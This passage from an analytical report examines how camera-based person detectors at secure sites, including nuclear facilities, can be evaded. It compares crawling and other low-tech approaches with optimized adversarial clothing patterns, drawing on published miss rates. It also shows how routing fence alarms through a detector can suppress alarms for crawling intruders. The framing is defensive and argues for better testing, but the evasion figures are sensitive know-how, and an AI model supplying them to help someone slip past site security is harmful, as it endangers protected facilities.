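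For most scenarios, including this one, the Home Office recorded three sets of video of about 24 hours each. Manufacturers and researchers could obtain a training set and a test set. Government testers kept the third set private and played it through the systems that companies submitted, so manufacturers could not tune their products to it.

Actors approached the fence in nine ways, labeled walking, running, walking with a ladder, crouch walking, crouch running, creep walking, crawling, dragging the body and log rolling. Sometimes two people approached together. The footage includes rain, snow, fog and darkness, along with foxes, rabbits, bats, insects on the lens and shadows through the fence.

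In the sterile zone, a system must raise an alarm whenever a person is present, moving or not, which is stricter than requiring an alarm only for motion. The parked-vehicle and abandoned-bag scenarios require an alarm for an object that has stayed still for over a minute. A system that had absorbed the car or bag into its background would fail these scenarios, so manufacturers have for many years had a reason to solve this problem.

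Under the i-LIDS rule, a system had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alarm. Later alarms counted as false, even if the intruder was still in view. Lohani and colleagues object that this penalizes useful alarms, since a guard who checked the picture would see a real person. Their scoring method ignores late alarms. On the second camera, the YOLO system had perfect precision under their method but poor precision under the i-LIDS rule, because it kept losing the same people and detecting them again.

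The ten-second limit is especially unsuited to slow approaches. If someone takes a long time to cross the zone, an alarm after the limit may still leave guards plenty of time to respond, but i-LIDS counts it as both a miss and a false alarm. The labels are also of little help in assessing slow movement, because they describe how people move rather than how fast. "Creep walk" probably comes closest to testing slow movement, but it may differ from an ordinary walk in posture as well as pace.

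The Home Office scored systems with a weighted version of F1, in which r is recall and p is precision:

F1 = (α + 1) r p / (r + α p)

Here α sets how much recall counts relative to precision, and is unrelated to the learning rate. The two count equally when α is 1. For live alarms in the sterile zone, the Home Office set it at 0.65, which favours precision because an operator has to deal with every alarm. For systems that only trigger recording for later review, it set α at 75, so recall dominated. A system with 90% recall and 60% precision would score 0.69 in the first role and 0.89 in the second.

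Like AP, this score can be high even when a system misses every approach of one kind. Suppose a test has 20 approaches of each of the nine kinds, and a system catches everything except the 20 log rolls, with 95% precision. Its score in the live role would be 0.92, against 0.97 if it had caught the rolls as well. The government did not publish the pass mark. The guide gives no detection rates by kind of approach, though the testers could have calculated them easily because every event has a label for the approach. The testers did give manufacturers feedback on their systems' deficiencies.

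### What came after i-LIDS

The government stopped distributing the i-LIDS datasets on 30 November 2014, according to its withdrawn web page *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, but BRE, a British testing company, continued to offer commercial evaluations. The programme later came under the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the British agency that advises on physical security, and has since closed. BRE Group's undated closure notice, *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*, mentions a consultation until April 2025 on a replacement. NPSA does not appear to have announced a British successor.

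The International Electrotechnical Commission published *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026) in February, an international standard that partly overlaps with i-LIDS. It gives methods for testing and grading software that analyses live video. It covers events including intrusion and loitering, and its difficulty levels account for night, poor light, camera shake and obscured targets. One annex contains i-LIDS scenario definitions, including the sterile zone, and others list Chinese and Korean test footage. Judging by its stated scope, the standard does not replace i-LIDS, which was also a government approval scheme with a private exam.

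European standards bodies approved the text without changes in March 2026. The European edition, SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), gives national members, including the British member, until 30 April 2027 to adopt it and until 30 April 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

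## Do simple tactics work better than optimized patterns?

No published study appears to have compared a simple tactic with an optimized pattern on the same detector, using the same people and scenes, though an obscure one may exist. The actors in the i-LIDS footage crawled, rolled and carried ladders, but none of the nine kinds of approach involved clothing designed to fool a detector. In studies of optimized patterns, volunteers stand, turn, walk and sometimes sit, but they don't crawl up to a fence or hide under a box.

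Pattern studies still contain some useful partial comparisons, because researchers often test a plain covering as a control and a few also vary the wearer's posture. When designers have access to the detector, their patterns cause far more misses than plain coverings of the same size. On other detectors the advantage is usually smaller and sometimes almost disappears. We can't infer from either result how a pattern compares with crawling or hiding in a cardboard box.

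### What a plain covering does

When Wu and colleagues covered people with an optimized pattern, YOLOv2's average precision (AP) in detecting them fell by 53 points. A plain grey rectangle over the torso accounted for about 16 of those points. It accounted for a larger share of the drop on a version of Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector. AP there fell from 82.2 to 50.0 with plain grey and to 21.5 with a pattern computed against YOLOv2, so covering the torso explains 32 of the 61 points lost, or just over half.

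Other unoptimized coverings did no better than grey on this detector. Its AP was 59.8 with random coloured noise and 51.6 with a crop from a Seurat painting that looks rather like the optimized pattern. On YOLOv2, the painting lowered AP slightly more than grey did (to 43.4 against 48.0), but far less than the optimized pattern. In a separate test with printed posters, the pattern performed poorly when the researchers held it upside down. The pattern must therefore exploit something specific that the detector has learned, and a busy print alone isn't enough. Patterns were also less effective when printed. Sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time and did not work well on other detectors.

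*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) includes similar controls, comparing its own pattern with seven earlier ones and three plain coverings. The oldest pattern, AdvPatch, comes from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), the first study to hide people from a detector with a printed pattern. All the patterns were optimized against YOLOv2. The table shows how often each covering led to a miss, counting any box with an IoU below 0.5 as a miss.

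| Covering | Missed by YOLOv2 | Missed by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 17.0% | 5.5% |
| Plain grey | 13.3% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 14.3% | 6.3% |
| AdvPatch | 52.6% | 25.7% |
| AdvReal (an earlier pattern from the same group) | 54.1% | 30.3% |
| AdvSerial | 89.7% | 79.2% |

The gap between plain and optimized coverings is large for both detectors, but the comparison doesn't include people without a covering, so part of the 17% for plain white may be misses that would have happened anyway. Every percentage also corresponds to a whole number out of 525, but the paper describes 3,696 simulated test images per pattern, so it is unclear which images produced these results.

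The 79.2% on Faster R-CNN is the least reliable figure. In another test in the same paper, patterns computed against YOLO detectors fooled Faster R-CNN in 3.8% to 29.9% of cases. The older patterns in the table fall within that range or just above it, but the new one is far above it, and Huang and colleagues do not explain why.

Plain coverings seem to have reduced detection much less here than in the tests by Wu and colleagues, probably in part because the images differ. COCO photographs include crowds and small, partly hidden people, and a rectangle over the torso can hide most of what the detector could use to recognize them. When the person is alone and in clear view, the head and legs remain visible. The measures also differ, because AP can fall when a person's score drops below that of a false box, even if the score is still above the threshold.

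The overlap rule can make a plain covering look as good as an optimized pattern. If a box needs an IoU of 0.9 to count as a detection, a plain white covering is counted as succeeding against YOLOv2 in 98.9% of images and the AdvSerial pattern in 99.4%, because the detector rarely draws such an exact box around anybody.

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) rendered virtual people in shirts and trousers with random or optimized textures. Faster R-CNN's average precision was 88.5 on people in the random texture and 0.03 on those in the optimized one. An unfamiliar texture over most of the body apparently did little harm by itself.

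Thermal cameras gave a different result for random coverings. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, asked volunteers to wear ordinary clothing, clothing with heat-blocking patches in random places, and clothing with the same number of patches in an optimized layout. Indoors, the detector YOLOv9 missed people in 7.1% of images with ordinary clothing, 26.5% with random patches and 80.1% with the optimized layout. Random patches therefore added about 19 percentage points to the miss rate, and the optimized layout added another 54. The outdoor results were similar, at 8.4%, 23.0% and 76.9%.

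These are the best controls in any of the physical tests, because the same volunteers wore all three kinds of clothing in the same positions. Zhu and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that clothing insulated all over had only a weak effect. The simplest covering therefore seems to work less well than a pattern against a thermal detector.

Unless a study also tests a plain covering, it is hard to tell whether a pattern does anything that a blank sheet would not. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared six patterns but no plain covering. On a scale where each detector's performance on unaltered pictures counts as 100, an older pattern called UPC lowered Faster R-CNN to 61.9. By the same calculation, the grey rectangle used by Wu and colleagues lowered their version of Faster R-CNN to about 61. The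 studies used different images and coverings, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it shows why patterns need to be compared with a plain covering.

The physical test by Yan and colleagues also lacked a plain sheet for comparison. They photographed people wearing a printed pattern from no more than 1.5 metres away. At that distance, part of the wearer may be outside the picture, and any sheet on the chest hides much of the rest.

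### A sheet on the chest is not a box

The plain white covering is a control only for the loss of visible torso, so its 17% should not be treated as the success rate of a low-tech tactic. The wearer is still upright with the head and legs visible, and the legs mattered most for detection in the European street photographs.

A box can hide the whole person, and crawling changes the body's outline, so either could cause many more misses than a white sheet. But crawling could cause hardly any misses if the detector's training set included enough people near the ground.

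Comparing results across studies does not settle the matter either. When Agarwal and colleagues changed virtual workers' poses from standing to kneeling or bending, YOLO11s's recall fell by 17 percentage points from 55%, a loss of about three in ten of its detections. In the indoor thermal test, YOLOv9 lost nearly eight in ten of its detections when people wore the optimized clothing. The pattern seems more effective in these two tests, but LiDAR detectors trained on data with no one lying down lost almost all their AP on lying people.

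In these experiments, the effect of posture alone ranges from moderate to almost total, depending largely on what the training set contained. The effect of a pattern depends on how closely the detector resembles the one the pattern's designers used. A comparison on a single detector could therefore favour either posture or patterns just because of the detector the researchers chose.

### When the wearer moves

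A posture test by Huang and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. They filmed people in ordinary clothing and in several patterns, in five indoor and five outdoor videos, and ran the small detector YOLOv5n on the frames. The people moved in six ways, one of which was "sneaking". The table shows the share of frames in which YOLOv5n detected the person.

| Movement | Ordinary clothing | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
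|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Sneaking | 100% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Running | 100% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| Turning around | 100% | 23.4% | 17.6% |
| Swinging the arms | 100% | 52.2% | 29.3% |
| Walking | 100% | 57.4% | 35.6% |

In ordinary clothing, the average confidence score was 0.92 for both sneaking and standing. If the result is taken at face value, the pattern clearly worked better than a low-tech tactic on the same detector and in the same scenes.

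This result doesn't tell us much about the Marines' tactics, though. Huang and colleagues do not define sneaking, and it was probably fairly mild. Ono also tested YOLOv5n, the smallest of the YOLOv5 models in his study, and its AP dropped by ten points on his extreme postures. If the sneaking had involved similar postures, the detector would probably have missed at least a few people or had a lower average score. The AdvSerial pattern also had an advantage over sneaking in ordinary clothes, because its designers had optimized it against YOLOv5n.

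Patterns are supposed to let the wearer walk normally, but AdvSerial worked least well when the wearer was walking. Huang and colleagues suggest that moving limbs hide parts of the pattern and expose parts of the body that it doesn't cover. Even so, the detector found the walker in only about a third of the frames, compared with every frame when the walker wore ordinary clothing.

Other studies support the explanation that hiding a pattern weakens it. The design in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) worked less well when the wearer sat or covered the shirt by hand. In tests with parts of the pattern masked out, the design in *DePatch* (2024) lost less of its effect than older ones did. Partial covering is evidently a common enough problem that designers now try to allow for it.

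In the thermal study, crossing the arms lowered the pattern's success rate from 81.1% to 60.8% for standing volunteers and from 77.5% to 56.2% for seated ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop of about 20 points to the arms covering the front of the pattern. They do not report results for ordinary clothing in each posture. Crossed arms may make a person slightly harder to detect in any clothing, in which case the pattern's own contribution fell by more than 20 points.

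None of these studies tested a pattern on someone crawling or rolling. The posture might itself cause misses but also hide or distort the pattern, so we can't simply add the two effects together. The combination might even work less well than the better of the two alone.

### A missed frame and a missed approach

Almost all the results for optimized patterns are measured per frame, and an intruder the detector misses in two thirds of frames may still set off an alarm in the rest. Root counted whole approaches instead, and by his account the robot did not detect any of the eight Marines at any point as they approached.

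YOLOv5n detected a walker with the AdvSerial pattern in 36% of frames. If frames were independent, a detector with that rate would have about a 99% chance of finding the walker at least once in ten frames. But Huang and colleagues designed the pattern to produce long runs of misses, so the real chance is probably lower.

In simulated video from a traffic camera, YOLOv2's longest run of missed frames had a median of about 11 frames and a maximum of about 29. At 25 frames per second, the rate of the camera in the physical tests, those runs would last about half a second and just over a second. Such a gap could be serious for a car that needs to brake. An alarm system watching someone cross a yard has more time, although short gaps can still interrupt a track and restart a timer.

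The effect on trackers was larger. With DeepSort, the longest gap rose from 10 frames in ordinary clothing to 74, or about three seconds at the same frame rate. With ByteTrack, it rose from 8 to 47. SiamRPN++ was barely affected (6 frames against 8). It searches each frame for a match to a small picture of its target instead of relying on a detector, but something else has to find the target first.

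These results show that a pattern can cause sustained failures, but not that the wearer could complete an approach without setting off an alarm. The length of the test clips may have limited how long a gap in detection could last. The Marines' contest tested complete approaches, which is more relevant, but it lacked the controls that make the pattern studies informative.

Baseline miss rates matter for whole systems too. Huang and colleagues also tested Sparse4D-v3, a detector for driverless cars that combines several cameras and uses information from earlier frames. It missed 36.0% of people in ordinary clothing. With the AdvSerial pattern it missed 65.8%, so the pattern added about 30 percentage points, less than half of the reported success rate. With AdvReal it missed 36.2%, almost the same as with ordinary clothing.

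### From one detector to another

Someone who designs a pattern needs the target detector or a good stand-in for it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, designed one set of outfits to fool an ordinary Faster R-CNN, and it hid the wearer from that detector in 96% of images. The same clothes hid the wearer in only 5% of images when tested on a version that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it.

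The protection was much weaker against clothes designed with this version in mind. Clothes optimized directly against it succeeded in 77% of images. Clothes optimized against three versions of Faster R-CNN together succeeded in 65% of images on this version and 96% on the ordinary one. Only two people modelled the clothes, and the physical test had no ordinary outfit as a control, so even the 5% may be misses that would have happened in any clothes.

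Zhu and colleagues found a similar but smaller drop. Their thermal clothing succeeded about 80% of the time against YOLOv9, but only 19% to 50% of the time against six other detectors. A design optimized against three detectors at once, none of them among those six, raised that range to between 57% and 68%. An attacker's ignorance of the exact model therefore does not fully protect a detector.

Newer detectors can also be harder to fool with a pattern computed against an old one. With a version of AdvSerial computed against YOLOv2, recall was 63.8% on YOLOv8n, 67.0% on YOLOv10n and 92.4% on YOLOv12n. AdvPatch, a pattern from seven years earlier, left recall on YOLOv12n at 95.4%, about three points higher. A plain covering might have worked as well, but Huang and colleagues do not report results for one on these detectors.

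Yan and colleagues report results more favourable to patterns. They computed patterns using each of eight detectors and tested them on each of the eight, using two public image sets. Every combination brought performance below 45 on their scale of 100. But all these tests used digital images, and none included a plain covering.

A person can crawl without having a copy of the detector's software, but whether crawling helps depends on the detector's training set, which an outsider usually can't see. The Marines had spent six days in front of the robot, so they could at least guess what would work. An intruder who has never seen the system's output can't be sure that either a simple tactic or an optimized pattern will work.

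### Which would an intruder choose?

Some security researchers think the comparison favors simple tactics because real attackers seldom bother with optimization. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that much of the field studies attackers who follow rules no real attacker would accept. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign doesn't need a computed sticker, because he can cover the sign or knock it over.

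In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that people who evade machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tricks. They drew on case studies that include phishing websites. The gradients in the title are the calculations behind most optimized patterns.

The argument is persuasive that more people could try simple tactics, since anyone can crouch, while designing a new pattern takes expertise and computing time. But a phishing gang can try thousands of variations at little risk and see which get through. An intruder at a fence may get one attempt and go to prison if it fails, so he has more reason to prepare. He could also copy a pattern, which is much easier than inventing one. The evidence is biased towards attacks that somebody noticed and understood, so it may leave out some of the more sophisticated ones.

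Even if intruders always chose the easiest method, this would not show that it works better. A burglar might try the door handle before picking the lock, even if the handle works less often. A site needs separate estimates of how often each attack is tried and how often it succeeds.

Optimized patterns have the advantage of leaving the wearer free to move. A person walking normally crosses a camera's view faster and with less effort than someone crawling, and can carry equipment or react to a guard. But the posture results show that AdvSerial worked less well on people who were walking than on people standing still.

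Simple tactics are also more obvious to anyone watching. A man moving under a box attracts attention, while observers may think a man in a strange shirt is just badly dressed. Some patterns are conspicuous too. *DAP* (2023), which introduces a more natural-looking design, describes the 2019 pattern as the strongest of the older ones against most detectors, but unrealistic and easy to notice.

How easily a pattern is noticed depends on the observer and the equipment. The thermal clothing looks ordinary to the naked eye because the patches are inside it, but an operator watching a thermal screen would see a person covered in dark squares. Software can also search for patterns. NAPGuard, a program trained to do this, flagged AdvReal in 352 of 525 photographs but AdvSerial in only one, so a program that easily spots one design may miss the next.

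At a site where operators check the cameras only after an alarm, a person the detector misses is equally safe from them under a box or in a patterned shirt. If guards also patrol or watch live video, they are more likely to notice the box than the shirt, and detector tests would not measure that difference.

### A fair comparison

In a fair test, the same people would follow the same routes in front of the same cameras, and several detectors would process the video. These should include the detector that the pattern's designers used and current models that they did not have. Results on the designers' detector would show what a well-informed opponent could do, but testing on it alone would favour the pattern.

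Each tactic needs its own control. To test a pattern, volunteers would also walk in ordinary clothing, in plain clothing of the same cut, and in an unoptimized print with similar colours. To test crawling, they would also walk the same route upright. They would also crawl in the patterned clothing, to show how the two effects combine. The order of the trials should be random, so that a change in the light doesn't affect only one tactic.

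Both teams should get the same time and information. Otherwise, a comparison between people improvising with a box and engineers who have the detector mostly measures the difference in access. One round could allow no access to the detector, a second could let both teams watch its output, and a third could give them a copy of it. The Marines had something between the first and second levels of access.

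The teams should also settle on their tactics before the scored runs. Suppose a detector misses 20% of ordinary approaches, and volunteers try ten useless tactics five times each. There is about a 45% chance that at least one tactic will go undetected in three or more of its five runs. Anyone who reports only that tactic will seem to have found a weakness. The same applies to a team that prints ten patterns and reports only the best.

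A comparison of tactics should record whether the system raised an alarm during each approach and, if so, how long the person had been in view by then. Reliable comparisons need far more approaches than the Marines made. If one tactic truly escapes detection in 40% of approaches and another in 60%, each would need about 100 approaches for an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Repeated approaches by the same few volunteers would provide less evidence than the same number by different people, because one person's way of crawling may be unusually easy to detect.

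The testers should also compare the detectors at the same rate of nuisance alarms. They could run each one on several days of ordinary footage, including animals, rain and moving branches, and set its threshold to allow the same number of alarms per day. Otherwise a detector could catch every crawling person just because its threshold is low enough that animals set it off too. Repeating the test at a few different alarm rates would show whether a tactic works only when the threshold is high.

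Finally, the test needs human observers who don't know when an intruder is coming. Some would judge alarms mixed with false ones, as an operator does, and others would watch live pictures without help from the software. If a is the chance that the software raises an alarm, h the chance that the operator then recognizes a person, and w the chance that somebody notices the intruder without an alarm, the site's overall chance of detecting him is:

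a × h + (1 − a) × w

Suppose the software raises an alarm for 70% of crawlers and 50% of walkers in patterned clothing, and that w is 5% for both. Among those who trigger an alarm, operators recognize 98% of the walkers but only 60% of the crawlers, because a low shape in the grass looks like an animal. The site then detects about 52% of the walkers and 44% of the crawlers, even though the software misses more of the walkers.

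## Closing the gap: training data, other sensors and testing at nuclear sites

If a fair test shows that a detector misses people who crawl, the site can retrain it or add a sensor that works on a different principle. Retraining is the first step, but in published experiments it has recovered only part of the lost detection performance. Nuclear sites also have fences, other alarms and guards, which may stop an intruder the camera missed.

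### Retraining on rare people

Huang and Ramanan used half of their 951 Precarious Pedestrian pictures for training and half for testing. About 475 pictures are very few for training a neural network, so they also created artificial ones. A game engine placed four to eight computer-modelled people in front of photographed backgrounds, in random poses and at random angles. Many of these pictures looked unlike any real street, so the researchers trained a second network to tell real pictures from artificial ones and selected the artificial pictures it rated most realistic.

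They compared several ways of combining the pictures, using the same detector each time and allowing one false box in every ten images.

| Training pictures | Miss rate on rare pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Ordinary street scenes (Caltech) | 58.8% |
| Artificial only | 83.5% |
| Real rare pictures only | 72.4% |
| Artificial, then real | 48.5% |
| Artificial, then real mixed with selected artificial | 46.0% |
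| The same, then real again | 42.5% |

The best combination found a little over a quarter of the people that the Caltech version had missed, but it still missed two in five people overall. Training only on the real rare pictures was worse than training on pictures of ordinary streets. A few hundred unusual pictures evidently can't teach a network what people look like in general, so they have to be added to a larger collection.

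It is harder to say how much the artificial people contributed, because the best version had trained on pictures from the same web searches as the test pictures and the Caltech version had not. Huang and Ramanan do not report a detector trained first on Caltech and then on the rare pictures. Artificial pictures clearly helped when the only alternative was 475 real ones, but ordinary photographs of pedestrians might have helped just as much.

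The retrained detector also did poorly on ordinary Caltech scenes. The researchers call its performance "lackluster" but give no figure. They suspect that the people in the two collections differ too much in size and proportions. Cao's retrained detector, which found more rotated people, also did worse on ordinary pictures. A site that retrains its detector on crawling people should check that it still detects people walking.

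### Artificial people since 2017

Newer computer-generated people move more like real ones. For *SynPlay* (Yim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), volunteers in motion-capture suits acted out the six traditional Korean games in the television series *Squid Game*. The researchers gave them the rules of each game instead of telling them which movements to make, hoping to record movements that nobody would think to describe. The resulting 73,892 images show 257 different motions from seven virtual cameras, three of them on drones.

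On their own, these images are a poor substitute for photographs. A small YOLOv8 detector trained only on them scored an AP of 5.3 on VisDrone, a large public set of drone pictures, against 19.7 for the same detector trained on real photographs. Training on the artificial images first and the real ones afterwards raised the score to 20.9. On a much smaller set of drone pictures, the same procedure raised AP from 44.0 to 66.5. An older collection of artificial images of people lowered the VisDrone score by about a point.

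Artificial people therefore seem to help most when real pictures are scarce, as they usually are for rare postures. But the tests by Yim and colleagues average results over everyone in the pictures, so they don't show whether the detector became better at finding people on the ground.

*Diversifying Human Pose in Synthetic Data for Aerial-view Human Detection* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) addresses posture more directly. Its software generates new poses and redraws an existing artificial person in them. Because it can't redraw someone accurately after a large change, it moves the body in small steps through a chain of similar poses. Detectors trained with these extra poses generally did better on three sets of drone pictures when few real examples were available, though these were again overall scores.

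The most relevant evidence about people on the ground comes from fall detection. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) combined staged falls, 12,000 artificial videos and a test set of genuine accidents. Models not trained for the task kept confusing fallen people with people lying down, while models trained on artificial scenes of fallen people did substantially better. This suggests that artificial examples can teach models to identify a rare state of the body, but the task was to label what was happening in a video, and a person detector first has to find the person.

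### How a quality filter removes kneeling workers

Shen and colleagues check every generated picture with a program that estimates where the joints are. If the estimate differs too much from the intended pose, they discard the picture. This removes garbled bodies. But joint-estimation programs make more mistakes on unusual poses, so the check may also remove some of the pictures the method was supposed to add.

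The filter in the construction-site pipeline that Agarwal and colleagues audited is similar. It keeps a person only if the detection score is at least 0.5 and the average uncertainty of the joints is at most 150 millimetres. When a worker kneels, his thighs may hide his shins and his arms may hide his hips. The software can then draw a good box around him but estimate the position of his knees with high uncertainty. If the average uncertainty exceeds the limit, the filter discards the whole example, including the box that a detector could have learned from.

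It is hard to measure how often this happens, because the rejected people's posture labels come from the same unreliable joint estimates. The researchers first matched each rejected person to the most similar group of poses, and many appeared to be kneeling. But when they added comparable errors to joint estimates they trusted, a similar share of those people also appeared to be kneeling or bent over. They therefore excluded the first result from their evidence and used four other clues.

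| Clue to a low posture | Pass rate of low postures, divided by that of other people |
|---|---|
| Wide, low box | 0.26 |
| Small vertical span of the body | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Appearance of the cropped picture | 0.50 |
| Joints realigned using the surrounding scene | 0.66 |

A ratio of 0.5 means that if 80% of other people pass the filter, only 40% of kneeling or deeply bent people do. The lowest ratio probably exaggerates the effect of posture, because a standing person whose legs are hidden also has a wide, low box. The other clues also have errors.

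These ratios give a rough idea of how common low postures were before filtering. Low postures make up 2.2% of the remaining examples. If they passed the filter at 0.66 times the rate of other postures, their original share was about 3.3%. If they passed at 0.26 times the rate, it was about 8.1%. Low postures were therefore already uncommon in the footage, and the filter may have reduced their share by a factor of 1.5 to almost 4.

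Allowing more uncertainty in the joints narrowed the gap, while changing the required detection score had much less effect. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose keeping every valid box for training the person detector and applying the stricter rule only to the joint labels. The proposal is sensible and takes little work, but they have not tested whether it improves detection.

It also can't recover everyone. The audit covered only people the pipeline's detector had found, and a kneeling worker the detector missed never reached the filter. A company that collects training examples with its own detector can therefore lose rare postures at two stages, because the detector misses some examples and the filter rejects others. Asking human annotators to mark everyone in a random sample of raw frames would reveal both losses.

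### Detecting clothes and heat

More training examples help a detector recognize more shapes, but a sensor based on different physics may not need to recognize shape at all. Ono's clothing camera, HitoMi-Cam, photographs a scene through four colour filters, three for visible light and one at the edge of the infrared. Common fabrics reflect these colours in different proportions from soil, plants and concrete. A very small network classifies each pixel as clothing or background using only that pixel's four brightness values, and the software draws a box around each patch of clothing.

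| Test scenes | HitoMi-Cam, AP | Best of five YOLOv5 models, AP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 34.0 | 97.8 |
| One man in extreme postures | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| Clothes laid on the ground | 93.5 | 53.8 |

The last row shows the method's main attraction, though the test favoured it. Ono drew the true boxes around the empty clothes alone, which are what his camera is meant to detect. He also chose the best of 42 training runs, partly because it produced few false boxes, so another run might do worse.

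The score on ordinary scenes was poor partly because the camera often merged people standing close together into one box, so most of them counted as missed in the AP calculation. A guard who only needs to know that somebody is there would still get an alarm. More serious errors occurred because some clothing reflected light much as the background did. In a separate outdoor check, the camera recognized only 71 of the 84 garments whose measurements were used to train it. It relies on daylight, and Ono has not verified that it works at night or indoors. These results fit his recommendation to use it alongside ordinary detectors, not in place of them.

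Thermal cameras work at night and record the heat that a body gives off in any posture. In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, the LiDAR detector PointPainting had an overall AP of 43.7 with colour images, and an otherwise similar version with thermal images had 52.2. PaintFusion, which combines LiDAR, colour and thermal data, had the highest overall AP. Extra cameras helped especially at long range, where an average of only nine laser points fell on each person.

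The benefit is much less clear for people lying down. The thermal version of PointPainting scored 2.9 on them, against 1.6 for the colour version. With thermal images added, another detector, BEVFusion, fell from 22.3 to 19.3 AP on people lying down. CenterPoint, which uses LiDAR alone, still had the highest score. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that thermal images made people on the ground easy to detect.

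The extra sensors also did not help detectors that had trained without anyone lying down. These detectors' AP on people lying down was close to zero with or without thermal cameras. The thermal camera presumably still recorded a warm body on the floor, but the network interpreting the image had learned to recognize people by their shape and had no examples of the shape of a person lying down.

Operators who want to detect people in unfamiliar postures therefore need to check how each sensor's data becomes an alarm. If every sensor feeds a network trained on upright people, they may all miss the same crawling person. HitoMi-Cam avoids this problem because it ignores shape. A simple rule that reports any warm object of roughly human size would also avoid it, but would report deer as well.

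### How nuclear sites layer their defences

A nuclear site relies on more than a single camera for its security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises operators to combine detection, delay and response in several layers, so that an intruder must get past more than one kind of measure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires power plants to be able to detect and assess an attack, intercept the attackers and stop them.

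In the simplest case, a sensor at the perimeter raises an alarm and an operator looks at camera pictures to judge what caused it. Fences, walls and locked doors slow the intruder down while guards respond. An alarm helps only if the remaining barriers delay the intruder for longer than the guards take to arrive, so earlier alarms are more useful. Slides published by GAIN (2021), a US programme that supports nuclear innovation, give this as a reason for detecting people before they reach the fence.

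Training slides in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) define the probability of detection as a product:

P_D = P_S × P_A

Here P_S is the probability that a sensor raises an alarm and P_A is the probability that the operator assesses it correctly. If a sensor responds to 90% of intruders and the operator correctly identifies 80% of those alarms, the site detects 72% of intruders. The agency, part of the US Department of Energy, doesn't count an alarm as a detection until somebody has recognized its cause. The formula leaves out the chance that a guard notices an intruder without any alarm, so its estimate is cautious.

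The slides also list nuisance alarms and assessment time among the factors that affect detection. Russell and Stern, in *Advancing Intrusion Detection Sensor Performance Using Deliberate Motion Analytics*, warn that too many nuisance alarms make security staff complacent. A more sensitive sensor raises P_S in the formula but may lower P_A by more.

Sites can limit this trade-off by combining sensors that respond to different physical effects, so that conditions that impair one do not impair the others. Pickrell (2025) calls this the principle of complementary sensors in *Detecting Waterborne Threats*. According to Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, such combinations cover a wider range of intruders and conditions if they are well designed and arranged.

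A sensor's P_S depends on how an intruder moves. If every tester walks upright, the result applies only to people who walk upright. Varied tests are especially important because intruders choose how they move. The NRC's guide to perimeter alarms, Regulatory Guide 5.44, therefore includes people who walk, run, jump, crawl and roll, much as the British i-LIDS footage did.

### When a missed person becomes an undetected entry

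How much a missed detection matters depends on what the software does in the alarm system. At some sites, a fence sensor raises the alarm and an operator looks at the picture without help from a detector, so a detector's miss would do no harm. At others, the detector can raise its own alarm in addition to the fence sensor's, so a miss removes only one of two chances to detect the intruder.

The risk is greatest when the detector filters fence alarms, so that an alarm reaches the operator only if the software also finds a person in the picture. This saves operators from checking hundreds of alarms caused by wind and animals. But if the detector misses a person, it also suppresses the fence sensor's correct alarm.

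The following example uses invented numbers. It assumes that the fence sensor responds equally well to walking and crawling, that the person detector detects crawling people less reliably than walking people, and that the two devices' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Walking intruder | Crawling intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Fence sensor alone | 90% | 90% |
| Detector alone | 95% | 30% |
| Alarm if either responds | 99.5% | 93% |
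| Alarm only if both respond | 85.5% | 27% |

The filter lowers detection of crawlers from 90% to 27%. Someone who tests it only with walkers would see detection fall from 90% to 85.5%, and might accept that in exchange for far fewer nuisance alarms. The same detector helps slightly in the third row but does serious harm in the fourth, so a site can't judge from its recall alone whether it is safe to install.

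Real systems can be more flexible than either rule. Sandia has spent years developing Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), software that combines alarms from several sensors and determines when one sensor's alarm is enough and when several must agree. According to *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026), it looks for deliberate motion to distinguish an intruder from natural causes of alarms, and can combine radar, radio, LiDAR, sonar and video. Pickrell says it uses "a form of AI" for this. The GAIN slides describe two layers of nuisance alarm suppression and a combination of machine learning with other statistical methods.

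DMA judges how something moves over time, so it may not share the weaknesses of a detector that looks for upright bodies in single frames. Its miss rate can't be estimated from results for COCO-trained detectors. But any software that removes nuisance alarms can also remove real ones. A site can find out how often this happens only by having people move through the monitored area in many different ways.

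The other layers also offer less protection if their errors are related. Suppose an intruder has to pass three cameras, each with an 80% chance of detecting him. If the cameras err independently, he has less than a 1% chance of passing all three undetected. If all three run the same detector and he crawls past each in the same way, the chance could be close to 20%. Buying the cameras from three manufacturers may not solve this, since different networks often make the same errors.

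Operators can also come to use the software as a filter for alarms, even if the system isn't wired that way. If the display draws a box around every person the software finds, an operator may take a picture without a box as proof that nobody is there and dismiss a correct alarm from the fence. Tests of operators should therefore include real intruders whom the software has failed to mark.

### What regulators and laboratories have said

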